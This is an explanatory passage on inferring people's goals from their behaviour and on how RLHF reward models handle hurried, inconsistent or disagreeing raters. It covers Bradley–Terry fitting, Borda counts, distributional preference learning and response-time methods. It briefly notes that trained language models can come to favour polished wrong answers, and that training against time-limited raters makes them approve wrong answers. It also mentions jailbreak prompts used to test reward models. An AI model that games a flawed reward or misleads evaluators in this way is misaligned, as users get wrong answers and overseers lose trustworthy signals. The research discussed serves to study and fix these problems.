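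Jacob, Gupta and Andreas first tested the method on simulated walkers in a maze with five exits of different value. The walkers planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred how far ahead they planned almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. The test favoured the method, because the walkers planned exactly as it assumed. Even so, the researchers attribute its remaining errors to mistakes about how much the walkers valued each exit, so knowing how far ahead someone plans is not enough to infer what they want.

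For chess, the researchers trained a small network on about 6 million Lichess moves and combined it with the kind of search used in Allie. Allie sets its search budget from predicted thinking time, whereas this method infers the budget from the moves people played. They fitted budgets on 50,000 moves by players in three rating ranges, from 800–1000 to 2000–2200, and tested them on another 12,040 moves.

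| Method | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| 100 simulations for everyone | 43.64% |
| Inferred pull towards human play, by player's rating | 43.77% |
| Inferred budget, by player's rating | 44.17% |
| Inferred budget, by opponent's rating | 44.17% |
| Inferred budget, by time control | 44.15% |

The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as we would expect if they measured how much people think. But inferring them improved accuracy by only about half a point over giving everyone 100 simulations. With a test set of this size, some of that gain could be chance.

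As with Allie, more search in the model need not mean that the player calculated more, since players who recognise more patterns also choose better moves. Opponents usually have similar ratings, so the result for opponents may largely repeat the one for players. The time control also doesn't show how much time a player had left for each move. A more direct test of haste would fit separate budgets to players with two minutes left and players with eight seconds left in similar positions.

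The chess experiment does not test whether the method can infer goals, because it assumes that everyone wants to win. A game about colours comes closer to testing this. A speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. A thoughtful speaker might call a purplish colour "blue" if another of the three is a more obvious purple. Here the budget is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will interpret the words. The experimenters know the speaker's goal but do not give it to the model, so they can check the model's inference against it.

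In 46,994 rounds between real people, the method inferred that the least successful pairs used words literally, while more successful pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. Modelling these differences hardly improved its accuracy in identifying the intended colour, which was 84.0% with budgets fitted by skill, compared with 83.9% for noisy rationality and 83.3% for a model that took every word literally. When the researchers fitted budgets by the difficulty of the round instead, accuracy fell to 82.7%. The words already revealed most of what the speaker meant, so a better model of the speaker's reasoning could add little.

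## Reward models trained on hurried and inconsistent judgements

Chatbot developers can find out what people want more directly, by asking them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between two answers from a language model, and a reward model fitted to their choices then guides the language model's training.

### From choices to scores

The standard formula for fitting a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal to the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 75% of raters prefer A, the best fit puts A 1.1 points above B, because ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. If 95% prefer A, the gap is 2.9 points.

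Besides noisy rationality, the model assumes that all raters share one set of scores, that they are equally reliable, and that none of them is more likely to choose the worse answer than the better one.

As in reward inference, choices alone cannot show whether a rater has a weak preference or judges noisily. A careful rater (β = 4) who thinks A is better by 0.25 points and a hurried rater (β = 1) who thinks A is better by a full point will both choose A 73% of the time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited choices do not resolve this ambiguity.

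The ambiguity is harmless if raters are equally noisy about everything, but they may judge recipes carefully and guess about tax law. The reward model would then learn only a small gap between right and wrong answers about tax, and the language model would get little extra reward for right ones. The size of the gap also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to make that choice.

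Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. According to Echenique and colleagues, these methods still assume that all raters share a single reward.

### How often raters agree

In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If every comparison had a correct choice and raters erred independently, 80% agreement would mean that each rater chose wrongly about 11% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). The agreement rate doesn't measure shared errors, because two raters who are misled by the same polished answer still count as agreeing.

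Researchers can test whether raters agree with themselves only by showing them the same material twice, and the most widely used datasets rarely include such repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets that contain repeated or very similar items, PRISM and PluriHarms. In both, raters give scores from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between two answers.

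In PRISM, people scored answers from language models. When the same person scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a request was. For requests with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

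These figures do not give an error rate for choices between two answers, because a rater who scores everything 20 points higher on a generous day may still rank the answers in the same order.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical answers very different scores. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at the time. But the classification depended partly on the topic. For example, they counted a changed score for a routine greeting as a lack of opinion, so the percentages partly reflect which answers appeared twice.

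### Haste as a hidden variable

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and the design of the rating interface among the circumstances that change people's judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such circumstances hidden context when the reward model does not receive them as input. The reward model then learns an average over them, just as a chess model that isn't given the clock time averages over hurried and unhurried players.

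Suppose raters compare a correct but plain answer with a polished wrong one. They make 70% of their judgements in a hurry and favour the wrong answer in 80% of those. When they judge carefully, they favour it only 10% of the time. The wrong answer wins

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.36 points higher than the correct one. As with the missing clock, collecting more judgements of the same kind would not help. The correct answer would come out ahead only if raters made fewer than 57% of their judgements in a hurry.

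Training the language model can turn this narrow majority into near certainty. Developers usually penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour, and the optimal policy then has the same form as in Allie's search, with the reward in place of the value Q. If the two answers were equally likely before training and the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, the trained language model gives the wrong one 97% of the time.

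The percentages are invented, and it is less clear how much time limits affect raters in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they did not measure its effect. Other researchers have found that training a language model against raters with limited time can make those raters more likely to approve wrong answers.

### Aggregation by Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

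BC(a) = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_{b ≠ a} P(a preferred to b)

Here n is the number of answers. Suppose careful raters make 60% of the judgements and rank a correct technical answer first, a polished but partly wrong one second, and polished nonsense last. Hurried raters make the other 40% and rank the partly wrong answer first, the nonsense second, and the technical answer last.

| Answer | Against the correct one | Against the partly wrong one | Against the nonsense | Borda count |
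|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, technical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polished, partly wrong | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Polished nonsense | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The correct answer beats each of the others, but the partly wrong one gets the highest score because it always beats the nonsense answer. Without the nonsense answer in the comparisons, the correct one would have come first. In this example, a hurried minority is enough to change the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count is known to sometimes pass over an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

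The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Real comparisons involve whatever answers the language model produced, so the learned rankings may differ from the Borda count. In a simulation that met the assumptions more closely, the learned scores followed the Borda count and differed from the average value of each option.

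That difference matters when a few people care a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose one point of usefulness by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users would choose the answer that leaves it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. They also caution that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

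### When errors cancel

The case for the standard method is that most errors are independent and cancel out in large datasets. If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of recognising the better answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Developers usually collect only one or a few judgements of each pair of answers, but the reward model can pool judgements of similar answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this argument. If raters misjudge the value of each answer by a random amount, and these errors are independent and have the same distribution for all answers, then under a mild further condition the reward model ranks the answers by their true average value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons nearly meet RLHF's assumptions, especially when one answer is clearly better.

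Errors don't cancel out when they lean in one direction. In the example with the polished answer, each judgement has only a 41% chance of being right. A majority of 101 such judgements is right about 3% of the time, so pooling is worse than asking one person. As with the chess models, pooling doesn't remove shared mistakes. A preference for long answers is probably one such mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the common problems with preference data, because longer answers look more helpful.

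Some evidence suggests that real inconsistency skews judgements in one direction. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than more consistent raters. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. However, part of the link between consistency and high scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The two would go together even if nobody was careless. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

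Disagreement between raters can harm a reward model even when neither side is wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a set of reward models, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led its early models to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. A likely reason is that conflicting judgements about content cancel out, leaving formatting as the best remaining guide to what raters chose.

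One answer to these problems is to model error better, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that these models treat different problems as one. A rater whose opinion depends on the wording still provides some information about values, unlike a rater who has no opinion.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed making the disagreement visible. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

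P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. An answer that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range in both.

They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The criterion was a hidden variable because the reward model did not receive it. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model matched the raters' choice of the more helpful answer.

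| Reward model | Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
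| Fixed scores, low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the score that the model predicts the answer will exceed 99% of the time. Using it penalises answers on which the two criteria conflict, such as a harmful answer that follows the user's request. The gain comes from this penalty rather than from learning a distribution, since the versions that used the average score did worse than the standard reward model.

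The method also detected missing information. In the version with normal distributions, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53% when it trained on both.

This approach would help less with haste. If hurried and careful raters disagreed about the polished wrong answer, it would have a wide range, and a cautious system would avoid it. But the correct technical answer would also have a wide range if hurried raters disliked it, so the system couldn't tell from the range which raters to trust.

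### Response time as evidence of strength

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. The drift-diffusion model, a standard theory of choice in psychology, describes this as gathering noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. If v is how much better A is than B in the rater's view, her evidence after time t is

E(t) = v · t + W(t)

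where W(t) is random fluctuation. She chooses A if the evidence reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a first. It follows that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2a in place of β. A stronger preference makes choices faster and more consistent, while a lower threshold makes them faster but less consistent. The careful and hurried raters who both chose A 73% of the time have thresholds of 2 and 0.5. On average they take 3.7 and 0.23 units of time to decide, so decision times can distinguish them even though they chose A equally often.

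Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned this into a simple estimate. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the average decision time leaves

average choice / average decision time = v / a

For a rater with a fixed threshold, this ratio ranks her preferences by strength. It adds the most information beyond her choices when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, a rater who chooses A 99% of the time takes 0.43 units of time on average, and one who chooses it 99.9% of the time takes 0.29. Telling them apart by their choices alone would take hundreds of observations, but their average times differ by a third.

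Li and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets, then simulated a system that asks those people questions to find their favourite option. The system was consistently less likely to pick the wrong option when it used response times as well as choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to neural networks and to data that need not repeat any comparison. They proved that, for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when using choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are included. Their method also predicted rewards more accurately on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between computer-generated images. However, they generated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model,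 so the test shows how much the method helps if that model is correct.

Both methods make simplifying assumptions about raters. Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same reward and that the threshold is known. Echenique and colleagues allow people to have different preferences and estimate the threshold from the data, but assume it is the same for all raters. Under that assumption, they proved that response times make it possible to recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly proves that a model cannot adapt to every new type of rater from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle in theory.

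Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real response times from 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They compared the direction of the estimated preferences with an average of the participants' individual preferences. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, their method reached 0.998, while the standard method, which uses choices alone, levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was small because the standard method was already close.

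For language models, the evidence is less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues allowed for differences in speed between raters by comparing each response time only with others from the same rater. In simulations, their method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% of the data. But with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared language-model answers, the method did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because raters also had to explain their choices and fill in other details.

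Agreement between raters was a more useful measure of preference strength than the raters' own reports. The MultiPref dataset has four judgements of each pair of responses, and treating unanimous choices as stronger preferences raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But agreement works as a measure of strength only if raters do not make the same errors.

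Reading time is a further difficulty. The formulas cover only the time spent deciding, but a rater has to read both answers first, and a long answer may take minutes. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time before a decision begins may depend on the text. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

Even accurate response times would not fix the example with the polished wrong answer. In the drift-diffusion model, a lower threshold moves choices towards 50% but never past it, yet the hurried raters chose the wrong answer 80% of the time. They must have been responding to different evidence, such as the polish, and not just gathering less of it. If they also answered quickly, a method that assumes everyone has the same threshold would treat their speed as a sign of strong preference and might score the wrong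 answer even higher.

### Judging by language models and by tests

Language models increasingly do the judging. In *TaP*, their agreement with human raters was close to 80% and reached 90% in one comparison, while different language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Other developers combine human and model judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models labelled the data under human guidance. Adding a retrieval step raised agreement with a trusted set of human labels from 87% to 93% on one measure and from 77% to 84% on another.

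Using a language model as a judge may remove errors that vary from one judgement to the next, because a model does not get tired or run short of time. It will not necessarily remove the errors people share, because developers assess these judges by how well they agree with people. In the invented example, a judge that always picked the polished wrong answer would match 59% of human choices, while one that always picked the correct answer would match 41%. High agreement between language models is not evidence of accuracy, because models that learned from similar text and ratings may make the same mistakes, and combining their judgements would not cancel them.

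For some tasks, developers can replace human judgement with a test, such as running a program or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. If the test is sound, a polished wrong answer gets no reward. Ghafouri and colleagues think rewards based on such tests may make human preferences less important in future, but point out that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Many of the judgements used there are about values, where there is no known solution to check against and people's opinions are often least stable.
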